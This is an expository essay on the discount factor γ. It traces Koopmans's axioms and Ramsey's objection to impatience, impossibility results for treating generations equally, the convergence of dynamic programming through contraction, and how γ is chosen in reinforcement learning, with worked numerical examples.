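By stationarity, putting the same consumption in front of every program doesn't change their ranking, so f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₂) + … ranks programs the same way as f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. Two such sums can rank all programs the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. Each function is therefore the same constant γ times the one before it. If we write u for f₁, the value of a program is u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + ….

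### Why γ must be below 1

So far γ could be any positive number. Let R(α) be the value of consuming α forever. That program is the same as consuming α once and then consuming α forever, so

R(α) = u(α) + γR(α).

If γ were 1, u(α) would be zero for every α, and consumption in period 1 could never matter. Sensitivity excludes this.

If γ were above 1, R(α) = u(α)/(1−γ) would have a negative denominator. Take γ = 1.1 and let a day of cake be worth 2 and a day of bread 1. Cake forever is worth −20 and bread forever −10, so the person prefers bread forever. But they also prefer any finite number of days of cake, followed by bread forever, to bread from the start. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude this case with a condition on the distant future called tail robustness. Koopmans's postulate about best and worst programs also excludes it, because adding days of cake before the switch to bread raises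 the value without limit, so no program is best.

Sensitivity excludes γ = 1 only in combination with continuity. The equation for R(α) assumes that an endless future has a finite value on the same scale as a single period, and continuity justifies that assumption. Compare a program that gives 1 per period forever with one that gives 0 in period 1 and 1+ε in every later period. Without discounting, the second program is better for any positive ε, because the gains eventually add up to more than the loss, but at ε = 0 it is worse. Continuity rules out such a jump in the ranking, so some permanent gain must be too small to make up for the loss of 1, which means later gains must count for less and less. The gain needed to make up for the loss is about 0.11 per period at γ = 0.9 and about 0.0101 at γ = 0.99.

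HET Website interprets sensitivity as an ethical condition that prevents a planner from starving the first generation for a permanent improvement. Sensitivity alone doesn't prevent this, because an undiscounted sum also counts the first generation's loss in full, and the permanent gain still outweighs it. Continuity protects the first generation only from being sacrificed for very small improvements. A planner with γ = 0.99 still accepts a loss of 1 today for a permanent gain of 0.02.

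### A hidden limit on utility

Bleichrodt and colleagues found several gaps in Koopmans's mathematics. Koopmans never stated exactly which programs people have preferences over. He proved his result only for bounded programs, and speculated that it might hold more widely without the postulate about best and worst programs. But the remaining postulates still imply that u has an upper limit, which excludes common utility functions such as the square root and the logarithm.

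To see why, suppose that consumption can be any amount of money, that more is always better, and that u has no upper limit. Then some program makes u(xₜ) larger than 1/γᵗ⁻¹ in every period. Each period adds more than 1 to the discounted total, so the total is infinite. Every program with an infinite total must rank above every program with a finite one.

Koopmans also assumed that the values of U fill an unbroken interval. Programs with finite totals would occupy the lower part of this interval and those with infinite totals the upper part. The lower part has no highest value, since a little more consumption in period 1 improves any finite program. The upper part has no lowest value, since a little less consumption makes an infinite program worse but leaves it infinite. The value on the boundary would then belong to neither part, which is impossible in an unbroken interval. So no program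 can have an infinite total, and u must be bounded.

Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms for choice under uncertainty turned out to have the same unintended consequence, because they too require people to rank every conceivable option.

The obvious repair is to consider only programs whose discounted utility is finite. But an axiom that mentions discounted utility assumes what it is meant to establish. Bleichrodt and colleagues found two conditions that refer only to preferences:

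- Constant-equivalence: for every program, there is some constant program that is exactly as good.
- Tail robustness: if a program is better than consuming β forever, it is still better when β replaces everything after a sufficiently late period, and after any later one. The same holds with "worse" in place of "better".

Tail robustness fails in the cake and bread example. Cake forever is worse than bread forever, but cake for any finite number of days followed by bread forever is better than bread from the start.

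The repaired theorem applies to any set of programs that includes all programs that eventually become constant. A discounted sum with a continuous, non-constant u and a γ between 0 and 1 represents someone's preferences if and only if those preferences are complete, transitive, sensitive to period 1 and continuous over programs that become constant by a given date, and also satisfy constant-equivalence, tail robustness, stationarity and the stronger independence condition. The preferences determine γ uniquely and u up to its zero point and unit, so the theorem also provides the cardinal measure Samuelson wanted.

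Some growing programs now fit. If consumption grows by 12% per period and u is the square root of consumption, then at γ = 0.9 each discounted term is 0.9 × √1.12 ≈ 0.95 times the one before, so the total is finite. If utility itself grows by 12% per period, the total is still infinite and tail robustness fails.

### Does the theorem make impatience rational?

The theorem shows that a person who accepts all the postulates must be impatient. Someone who thinks impatience is a mistake can therefore reject one of the postulates. The British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey took this view of impatience in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), a paper on how much of its income a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination.

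Ramsey objected to pure time preference, not to discounting for interest or risk. The objection is more persuasive when the payoffs go to different generations than when one person chooses between their own earlier and later pleasures. Ramsey avoided infinite totals by assuming a highest attainable level of utility, called bliss, and looking for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. If a society approaches bliss quickly enough, the shortfalls add up to a finite number even though the utilities don't.

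Traeger's *Once Upon a Time Preference* (2012) lists Pigou, Harrod, Solow and Koopmans himself among later advocates of a zero rate of time preference. Harrod called discounting "a polite expression for rapacity".

Traeger also notes that Koopmans assumed an endless and certain future, and both assumptions matter. With a known last period, equal weights give a finite total. Consuming α until the end is then no longer the same as consuming α once and then for that same number of periods, so the argument against γ = 1 fails.

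Uncertainty makes stationarity more demanding. In another of Bastianello and Faro's examples, a firm can invest in solar or in carbon, and thinks the Democrats and Republicans are equally likely to win an election. Solar earns a subsidy of 10 if the Democrats win, and carbon earns 10 if the Republicans win, so the firm is indifferent. Now suppose the subsidy comes a year later, and in the meantime every firm gets a tax cut worth 7 if the Republicans win. Solar then leaves the firm with 10 if the Democrats win and 7 if the Republicans win, while carbon leaves it with either nothing or 17. A cautious manager may now prefer solar, but the strong form of stationarity requires the manager to remain indifferent.

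Traeger goes further and derives a pure time preference of zero from a different set of axioms. In his model, people dislike risk itself, not only the uneven consumption it causes. They rank lotteries the same way at every date and place no value on learning something early if they cannot use the information. Together these conditions rule out impatience, though people still give less weight to uncertain future welfare. The result depends on the extra aversion to risk. The standard discounted model satisfies the other conditions at any discount rate, so Traeger's theorem doesn't show that everyone who discounts is irrational either.

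### Treating all periods equally

If impatience is a mistake, it should be possible to rank endless streams while treating every period alike. Two theorems limit how well anyone can do this. Both use the following conditions on streams of utilities:

- Equal treatment: exchanging the payoffs of finitely many periods leaves a stream exactly as good as before.
- Strong Pareto: raising the payoff in at least one period without lowering any other makes a stream better.

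Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied what different sets of axioms imply about impatience. One result, which economists also credit to Menahem Yaari, is that no complete and transitive ranking of streams of utilities between 0 and 1 satisfies equal treatment, strong Pareto and continuity. Continuity is again based on the largest difference between two streams in any one period.

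For a proof, let x be a stream that starts with 0 and then contains a block 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n−1)/n for every whole number n. Let y be the same stream with its first payoff raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, y is better than x.

Adding 0.1 to every payoff in x's block for n = 10 changes the block from 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 to 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. The first payoff and this block together now contain the same numbers as in y, in a different order, and the two streams agree everywhere else. By equal treatment, the new stream is as good as y, yet it differs from x by at most 0.1 in any period. Adding 0.001 to every payoff in the block for n = 1,000 instead gives a stream that is as good as y and within 0.001 of x. Larger values of n give streams as good as y that are arbitrarily close to x, so by continuity x must be at least as good as y, which contradicts strong Pareto.

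Diamond also considered a looser kind of closeness, in which streams approach each other if their payoffs do so at each date separately. A stream with a single payoff of 1 at date n and zeros elsewhere then approaches the stream of zeros as n grows. Equal treatment makes each such stream as good as one with the 1 at the start, so it conflicts with continuity unless a payoff of 1 at the start is no better than nothing. This kind of continuity already assumes that sufficiently distant payoffs make almost no difference.

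Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped the continuity assumption in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003). They required only a function that gives every stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. No such function satisfies both equal treatment and strong Pareto, even if each payoff can take only two values, such as 0 and 1.

Their proof uses the fact that there are more real numbers than fractions. Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that equals 1 in period n if qₙ is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with one of its zeros raised to 1. By strong Pareto, W(y(r)) is greater than W(x(r)), so there is a gap between the two values.

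For any larger number s, the stream x(s) has all the ones in x(r) and infinitely many more, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. The stream y(r) has just one more than x(r). If that extra 1 falls where x(s) has a 0, we can swap it with a 0 of y(r) in a period where x(s) has a 1. This doesn't change the value of y(r). Either way, x(s) is then at least as high as y(r) in every period and higher in infinitely many. So W(x(s)) is greater than W(y(r)), and the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r.

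So each real number r has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be as many fractions as real numbers, which is false.

Svensson (1980) proved in *Equity Among Generations* that a complete ranking can still treat all generations equally if it doesn't have to assign a number to each stream. But his proof doesn't supply a usable rule. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that any complete ranking that treats all generations equally and satisfies strong Pareto depends on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them.

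Neither impossibility theorem shows that equal treatment is incoherent. A person who rejects impatience can give up continuity and numerical scores. One argument for giving up continuity is that any permanent gain, however tiny, adds up to an unlimited amount, so the jump between no permanent gain and a tiny one reflects a real difference. An argument against is that a planner who cannot measure such tiny gains could never be sure which policy is better. Kenneth Arrow found Koopmans's argument hard to escape and accepted it with some reluctance.

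### The overtaking criterion

Economists who want to avoid discounting often use the overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965. It compares the running totals of two streams. The first stream is at least as good as the second if, from some period onward, its running total is never lower. It is better if the second is not also at least as good as the first.

This criterion can rank many streams whose totals are both infinite, such as 2 per period forever over 1 per period. It also treats periods equally, since swapping finitely many payoffs leaves the running total unchanged after the last period swapped. Unlike the long-run average, it counts a one-off gain, so 5, 1, 1, 1, … beats 1, 1, 1, 1, …. It even ranks an alternating stream higher when the good period comes first. The running totals of 3, 1, 3, 1, … are 3, 4, 7, 8, …, and those of 1, 3, 1, 3, … are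 1, 4, 5, 8, …, so the first stream's total is never lower.

The criterion fails to rank streams that keep passing each other:

| Running total after period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, … | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The first stream has the higher total after every odd period and the lower total after every even one. By this comparison, neither stream is better, and they are not equally good either. Discounting ranks the first stream slightly higher. At γ = 0.9, it is worth 20.05 and the second is worth 20.

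HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* says that a partial ranking may not be enough to identify a social optimum, and presents discounting as the way to get a complete one. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, extended Basu and Mitra's result to show that no numerical score preserves the overtaking criterion's rankings, whatever notion of closeness between utility streams one uses.

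Even where the overtaking criterion ranks every available option, there may be no best one. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward that grows a little with each step it waits. Waiting one more step is always better than collecting now, but waiting forever is the worst option, because the agent never collects the reward.

Some problems do not require impatience. In a growth model published in 1965, Koopmans tried positive, zero and negative discount rates and found that zero was the smallest for which an optimal path exists. This ruled out only negative rates, under which later utility counts for more than earlier utility. A discussant in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* explained that the restriction comes from the infinite horizon, since the same method also works at negative rates when the horizon is finite. Koopmans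 described excluding negative rates as adjusting preferences to opportunities.

### Koopmans's doubts about independence

According to *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, Koopmans's writings of 1964 and 1972 show that he was quite uncomfortable with his result on discounting. Frederick and colleagues note that he had already admitted in 1960 that the independence postulate was not very realistic, because goods consumed in different periods can complement each other just as goods consumed together do. The experiment with the French and lobster dinners is an example.

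The stronger independence condition also faces an ethical objection. Suppose the first two generations can have either (1, 6) or (2, 3). If every later generation gets 9, the first two are the poorest either way, and a planner might choose (1, 6) for its higher total. If every later generation gets 2, choosing (1, 6) leaves one generation worse off than all the others to make another much richer, so a planner who cares about inequality might choose (2, 3) instead. In each case the two programs differ only in the first two periods, so the condition requires the planner to make the same choice in both.

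Becker and Boyd report similar objections from economists. Irving Fisher held that a person's impatience should depend on the size and shape of their income stream. John Hicks argued that what someone would give up today for more consumption at a later date should depend on what they plan to consume just before and after that date. A fixed discount factor also leads to odd predictions. At a constant interest rate, a consumer tries to save or borrow without limit unless the interest rate equals their discount rate. If households differ in patience, the most patient one eventually owns all the capital, as Ramsey had conjectured.

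Koopmans's recursion doesn't require the stronger condition, so it allows impatience to vary with consumption. In a version by Larry Epstein and Allan Hynes, which Becker and Boyd describe, the value of a program is (U−1)e^(−u), where u comes from this period's consumption and U is the value of what follows. Consuming the same amount forever gives a discount factor of e^(−u), which is 0.95 at u = 0.05 and 0.90 at u = 0.1. People in this version become less patient as they get richer, so at an interest rate of 7% a saver's consumption can settle where the discount rate is also 7%, instead of growing forever. The saver is still time consistent and can still solve a long problem one period at a time.

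## How did discounting make dynamic programming converge?

Koopmans's recursion splits the value of a program into what happens now and the value of everything after it. Dynamic programming uses the same split to find good decisions, turning one problem about the whole future into a series of problems about the next step. Mathematicians and economists working on supply, repair and strategy developed it in the early 1950s. Many had ties to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica that worked mainly for the US military. Only some of them used a discount factor, and those who did gave it different meanings.

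### Interest rates, stopping games and gold mines

Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, asked how much stock an organization should hold when demand is random. Storage costs money, each order carries a fixed charge, and running out brings a penalty. They studied a simple rule: when stock falls to a level s or lower, order enough to bring it back up to S. If l(y) is the expected loss in a period that starts with stock y, the total expected loss L satisfies

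L(y) = l(y) + α × (the expected value of L at the next period's stock).

For a business, Arrow and colleagues set the discount factor α to 1/(1+ρ), where ρ is a market interest rate. A nonprofit such as a hospital would have to work out its own value of α.

The discount factor α also made the equation for L(0) solvable. L(0) is the total discounted loss starting from an empty store, and its coefficient in the equation is zero at α = 1, so the equation has a solution only for α below 1. As α approaches 1, L(0) grows without limit, but (1−α)L(0) approaches the long-run average loss per period. A store that loses 3 per period on average has an L(0) of roughly 300 at α = 0.99 and 3,000 at α = 0.999. Arrow and colleagues suggested minimizing the average loss if the policymaker did not want to discount.

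They do not cite Samuelson, and they cite Koopmans only for work on production and the allocation of resources, which came nine years before his axioms on impatience. They also regretted learning too late about Pierre Massé, who had published two volumes on reserves and economic planning in Paris in 1946.

In Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games of 1953, the chance that the game would end discounted future payoffs, as interest did in the inventory model. Two players choose moves at the same time. The moves and the current state determine how much one player pays the other, the probabilities of the next state, and the probability that the game ends. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game.

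Kalogiannis (2021) shows in *Shapley's Stochastic Games* that if every step ends the game with probability at least s, and no payment exceeds M, the expected total cannot exceed M/s. This is the earlier limit r_max/(1−γ) with 1−s in place of γ. Unlike a single fixed γ, the chance of ending can depend on the players' moves.

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, gave dynamic programming its name. He stated its central idea, the principle of optimality, in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954): whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. One of his favourite examples was a gold-mining problem, which Bellman and Lehman, in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, studied at length. Two mines hold amounts x and y of gold, and there is one delicate machine. Used in the first mine,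 it survives with probability p₁ and brings up a share r₁ of the gold there. Otherwise it breaks and produces nothing more. The second mine works the same way with p₂ and r₂. The largest expected haul is

f(x, y) = max{ p₁[r₁x + f((1−r₁)x, y)], p₂[r₂y + f(x, (1−r₂)y)] }.

Future gold counts for less here because the machine may break before mining it, and how much less depends on which mine the owner chooses.

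Bellman sometimes used a recurrence with no discount factor, as in *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957), where he considered when to inspect and repair a machine. He studied how the total gain over N steps behaves as N grows. If every state can follow every other state whatever the decisions, the best total grows like N × r, where r is a constant gain per step. The paper cites only his own work and that of his RAND colleague Stuart Dreyfus.

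Mathematical convenience influenced the choice of criterion. In *On the Optimal Inventory Equation* (1955), Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross wanted a measure of cost that was "both realistic and analytically malleable".

Ronald Howard's book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) covered problems with and without discounting, using the long-run average for those without. David Blackwell credited Howard with solving the discounted problem. In the abstract of a 1962 paper, reproduced by Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell defined the discount factor β so that a unit of income n days ahead is worth βⁿ. This treats β as a price on later income, though Blackwell did not tie it to a market rate. He called the undiscounted case, β = 1, "substantially more difficult".

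### The Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the largest expected discounted total that a decision maker can get from state s. By the principle of optimality, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ × Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) ].

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward, p(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. For the bus engine described earlier, with γ = 0.9, there are two equations:

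- V(low) = 1 + 0.9 × [½V(low) + ½V(high)]
- V(high) = max{ 0.2 + 0.9V(high), −0.5 + 0.9V(low) }

The two options in the second equation are to keep the high-mileage engine and to replace it. (Replacing a low-mileage engine never pays, so the first equation leaves it out.)

V appears on both sides of the equation, so we cannot solve for it directly. Value iteration starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. One pass through all the states is called a sweep. If the first guess is zero everywhere, n sweeps give the best discounted total over n steps.

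| Sweeps | V(low) | V(high) | Largest error | Guaranteed limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.34 | 4.81 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.4 | 3.91 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 0.89 | 3.47 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 3.69 | 2.66 | 1.65 | 1.86 |
| 44 | 5.30 | 4.26 | 0.046 | 0.052 |

The true values are 5.34 and 4.31. The guaranteed limit in the last column is the starting error multiplied by 0.9 for each sweep.

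### Why the sweeps converge

Write TV for the result of one sweep on a guess V. Take a second guess W, and let D be the largest difference between V and W in any state. Each sweep shrinks this difference by at least the factor γ:

1. Pick a state and an action. The immediate reward is the same under both guesses, so it cancels when we subtract one bracket in the Bellman equation from the other.
2. What remains is γ times a weighted average of the differences between V and W. Each difference is at most D, so the average is too, and the brackets differ by at most γD.
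3. If no action's score changes by more than γD, the best score cannot change by more than γD either. So TV and TW differ by at most γD in every state.

Mathematicians call an operator with this property a contraction. If W is the true solution, sweeping leaves it unchanged, so each sweep multiplies the error of any other guess by at most γ.

We still need to show that a solution exists. If the first sweep changes the guess by at most d, the second changes it by at most γd, the third by at most γ²d, and so on. These changes add up to at most d/(1−γ), so the guesses converge to some limit V\*. Applying T to a guess close to V\* gives a guess at least as close to TV\*, so the sweeps also converge to TV\*. A sequence can have only one limit, so TV\* = V\*, which means V\* solves the equation.

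There is only one solution. If two solutions differed by D, a sweep would leave both unchanged but also bring them to within γD of each other, which is possible only if D is zero.

The same reasoning gives a rule for when to stop sweeping. If the last sweep changed no value by more than d, the remaining error is at most γd/(1−γ). In the bus example, the tenth sweep raises the values by about 0.184, so the error is at most 9 × 0.184, or about 1.65. At γ = 0.999, the multiplier γ/(1−γ) is 999, so a change of 0.001 in the last sweep could leave an error of almost 1.

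The result also implies that the best policy can be stationary, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. The first n steps of any plan, even one that depends on the whole history, are worth at most what n sweeps from zero give. The later steps add at most γⁿr_max/(1−γ), which vanishes as n grows, so no plan can be worth more than V\*. A stationary policy can earn V\* by picking a maximizing action from the Bellman equation in each state. The policy's value solves the same equation with its own actions in place of the maximum, and by the same proof that equation has exactly one solution. V\* satisfies it, so the policy earns V\*.

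Shapley had used this argument in 1953 for two players. His version replaces the maximum with the value of a one-round game between the players, which also cannot change by more than the largest change in any payoff. Each sweep therefore multiplies the error by at most 1−s, and both players have stationary optimal strategies, possibly randomized.

### What a higher γ costs

Because of the contraction, n sweeps are guaranteed to cut the error at least a hundredfold if γⁿ is at most 0.01. The smallest such n is also the number of steps after which at most 1% of the total discount weight remains. The last column of the next table assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the sweeps start from value estimates of zero.

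| γ | Sweeps to cut the error a hundredfold | Sweeps to bring the error below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 11,508 |

Cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 4.6 effective horizons. Reaching a fixed accuracy takes longer than that at high γ, because the values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), which makes the starting error larger. *Solving H-horizon, stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log(H)* (revised 1989) gives a faster method for problems with a long deadline. The method's running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but still in proportion to 1/(1−γ).

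These numbers are worst cases for the values, and a good policy often appears much sooner. In the bus example, replacing the high-mileage engine is better whenever V(low) exceeds V(high) by more than 0.78. The difference is 0.8 after one sweep, so the second sweep selects the right action even though both values are far too low. Most of the remaining error is the same in both states and doesn't affect the choice. Each sweep multiplies this shared error by 0.9 and at least halves the rest.

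Howard's policy iteration takes advantage of this. It computes the exact value of a policy by solving a set of linear equations, switches to any action that looks better under those values, and repeats. Suppose the bus manager starts by never replacing the engine. At γ = 0.9, the low-mileage engine is then worth 3.45 and the high-mileage engine 2. Replacing the high-mileage engine would give −0.5 + 0.9 × 3.45 = 2.61, so the manager switches. Under the new policy, the low-mileage engine is worth 5.34 and the high-mileage engine 4.31, and no further switch helps. Each switch improves the policy and there are finitely many stationary policies, so the process must end. A round takes more computation than a sweep, especially when there are many states.

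### What breaks at γ = 1

Without discounting, if one guess is 10 higher than another at every state, it is still 10 higher after a sweep. The proof fails because it requires that gap to shrink.

Without discounting, the equation may have no solution. If a single state gives a reward of 1 per step, its value V would have to satisfy V = 1 + V, which no finite number does. The bus example has the same problem because its best policy earns an average of 0.5 per period, so the totals keep rising by about 0.5 per sweep, consistent with Bellman's formula N × r.

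The equation may also have too many solutions. Suppose someone can take a prize of 1 or wait without penalty and choose again. Then V = max{1, V}, which holds for every V of 1 or more. If sweeping starts from 5, it stays at 5, so waiting forever appears to earn 5 when it earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the equation becomes V = max{1, 0.9V}, and the only solution is 1.

Subtracting the average growth does not always make the total converge either. If a process alternates between rewards of 1 and 0, starting with 1, its total minus half the number of steps alternates between ½ and 0 forever. Schweitzer and Federgruen (1977), in *The Asymptotic Behavior of Undiscounted Value Iteration in Markov Decision Problems*, found the exact conditions under which the total after n steps, minus n times the average reward per step, converges to a finite limit.

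Fixing the number of steps avoids these problems. The notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) explain that γ = 1 is then acceptable, because a finite sum cannot diverge. The decision maker works backwards from the last step.

An undiscounted problem without a fixed deadline is still well behaved if every stationary policy is certain to reach an end state that has zero reward. The 1989 paper calls such policies "proper" and refines an earlier result by Hoffman to show that sweeps are still contractions if we weight errors differently in different states.

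The weight w(s) can be the longest expected time to the end from state s under any policy. Whatever the decision maker does in s, one step passes, and the expected time left afterwards is at most w(s) − 1. So if the error in each state was at most c × w(s) before a sweep, it is at most c × (w(s) − 1) after it. If w_max is the largest of these times, each sweep multiplies the weighted error by at most 1 − 1/w_max, so w_max acts as the effective horizon. In the prize example, a policy of waiting forever never reaches the end, so this guarantee does not apply.

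### How γ entered reinforcement learning

In 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson published *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems*. Their system learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its only feedback was a signal of −1 when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track. Since failure might come long after the mistake that caused it, one part of the system learned to predict failure and supplied feedback at every step:

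learning signal = reward now + γ × (prediction now) − (previous prediction).

They set γ to 0.95 so that predictions would fade when no failure followed, as an animal's conditioned response fades when rewards stop. If the prediction stays at p and the reward is zero, the learning signal is 0.95p − p = −0.05p, which pushes the prediction towards zero. At γ = 1 the signal would be zero, and a false prediction of failure could last indefinitely. They used γ to make the learning rule behave well, not to represent an interest rate or a risk of death.

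Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) turned this way of learning from successive predictions into a general method. Much of the paper needs no discounting because it deals with processes that are certain to end. In its best-known example, a walker starts in the middle of five squares and steps left or right at random until it leaves the row, and the task is to predict whether it will leave on the right. The expected times to the end from the five squares are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 steps, so each undiscounted sweep reduces the weighted error to at most 8/9 of its previous value. Sutton introduced γ for predicting a running total that may never end, where γ determines how much the prediction depends on the near or the distant future.

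Christopher Watkins connected this research to dynamic programming in his Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). His method, Q-learning, estimates Q(s,a), the discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

r + γ × (the largest Q available in the next state).

This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with one observed reward and next state in place of the expected ones. Watkins took the discounted criterion from dynamic programming, so his method kept the contraction property. He and Peter Dayan published a detailed proof in 1992 that the estimates converge if rewards are bounded, the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and the steps towards the target shrink at a suitable rate.

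Learning from samples can be far slower than sweeping. Rawat contrasts the geometric convergence of dynamic programming with the sublinear guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which each further improvement takes longer than the last. The difference is large even with one state, one action and a constant reward of 1. At γ = 0.9, sweeping cuts the error a hundredfold in 44 steps. If the learner instead moves 1/n of the way to its target on the nth update, as in an ordinary average, that update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1/n, and the same hundredfold cut takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ updates. Larger steps make learning much faster, but when rewards are random they also make the estimates noisier.

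## How is the discount factor chosen in reinforcement learning?

Researchers often train reinforcement-learning systems with a discount factor that doesn't match how they judge the results. For example, they usually compare Atari-playing systems by total score, which counts every point equally (γ = 1), but train them with a smaller γ, as Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) note in *POMRL*. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), systems built on neural networks generally perform much more stably with γ below 1, even when the objective has no discounting.

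Reinforcement learning involves two distinct discount factors. The evaluation discount factor is the weighting used to judge the results, and the training discount factor is the γ in the learning algorithm.

Rawat explains that economists treat γ as a basic fact about a person's preferences, while reinforcement-learning researchers often treat it as a setting for the user to tune. An economist who changes γ is therefore changing the claim about what the person wants. An engineer can change the training γ without changing the goal, then use the evaluation γ to check whether the change helped.

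The traditional reason to train with a lower γ than the one used to judge policies is to save computing time. Suppose the manager in the bus engine example judges policies at γ = 0.99. Starting from high mileage, replacing worn engines is then worth 49.3, and never replacing them is worth 20. A planner finds the better policy with any γ above about 0.61. At γ = 0.7, value iteration needs 13 sweeps to cut the error a hundredfold, compared with 459 at γ = 0.99. With γ below about 0.61, the planner never replaces the engine, and the manager loses 29.3.

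### Planning from limited data

Unlike the bus planner, which has the true probabilities, a planner that must estimate them from data may find a better policy with a lower γ, even with unlimited computing time.

For example, job A pays 1 today and job B pays nothing today. Either job may lead to a permanent position that pays 1 per day from tomorrow, and the true chance of this is 60% for A and 40% for B. Evaluated at γ = 0.99, A is worth 60.4 and B is worth 39.6. A planner doesn't know these chances, but has seen two people take each job. There is an 18% chance that B led to more permanent positions than A among these four people. In that case, a planner who uses γ = 0.99 and trusts the sample chooses B and loses 20.8 in expected value. A planner who uses γ = 0.4 values the permanent position at 0.67 at most, and so always chooses A because it pays 1 today.

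The low γ is harmful if the true chances are 10% for A and 90% for B, because the planner still chooses A and loses 78.2. More data would make a planner with γ = 0.99 more reliable in both cases, but would never change the choice of a planner with γ = 0.4.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, compare this trade-off to overfitting in statistics, where a model with too much freedom fits the noise in its data. They fix the states, actions and rewards, and count the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, assuming no ties, the only such policy takes the highest immediate reward in each state. Raising γ never rules out a policy that was already counted. For γ close enough to 1, there are at least |A|^(|S|−2) such policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number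 of states, unless the highest reward is available in every state. With two actions and 10 states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

Raising γ never removes a policy from the set of policies that are optimal in some environment, because a slower environment can offset the higher γ. For example, a policy that is optimal in one environment at γ = 0.5 is also optimal at γ = 0.9 if the environment is modified to stay in the same state with probability 8/9 at each step and otherwise change as it did originally.

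### The error bound and the experiments

Jiang and colleagues define the planning loss as the largest amount, over all starting states, by which the planner's policy falls short of the best one. They measure it in the true environment at the evaluation discount factor γ_eval. If the planner knows the rewards and has n observations of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1−δ,

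loss ≤ R_max × (γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + 2R_max/(1−γ)² × √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n)).

R_max is the largest possible reward, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at the training γ. The first term is the loss from planning with the wrong γ, and it is zero when γ = γ_eval. The second term is the loss from errors in the estimated probabilities. It grows with γ and halves when the planner has four times as much data. The table shows how the terms change for γ_eval = 0.99 and R_max = 1.

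| Training γ | First term | Number multiplying the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 20,000 |

No policy can lose more than 100 here, so the bound is very loose. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bound for random environments with 10 states and two actions. It was lowest at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples, at γ_eval with more than 900,000, and at an intermediate γ only between these amounts.

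In experiments, an intermediate γ is best with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 environments of the same size and evaluated policies at γ = 0.99. The planner estimated each environment from 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of 10 random actions. The best training γ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. Arumugam and colleagues replicated the pattern.

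The number of steps a planner looks ahead can have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues gave UCT, a method that chooses actions by simulating possible futures, the exact rules of a test problem. The best search depth increased as they raised the number of simulations per decision from 5,000 to 100,000. With few simulations, looking further ahead made the results worse.

Nobody can calculate the best γ from the bound without knowing the true environment. Jiang and colleagues instead suggest cross-validation: plan on part of the data with several values of γ, test each policy on the rest at γ_eval, and keep the γ that does best. In their experiments, this came close to the best fixed γ at every data size. The method can fail when a small test sample makes the environment look less random than it is, which favours a short-sighted policy.

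A low γ seems to help by restricting the planner's choice of policies, and other restrictions can work too. Arumugam and colleagues left γ unchanged but made the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random. The results nearly mirrored those for γ, in that some randomness helped and the best amount fell as the data grew.

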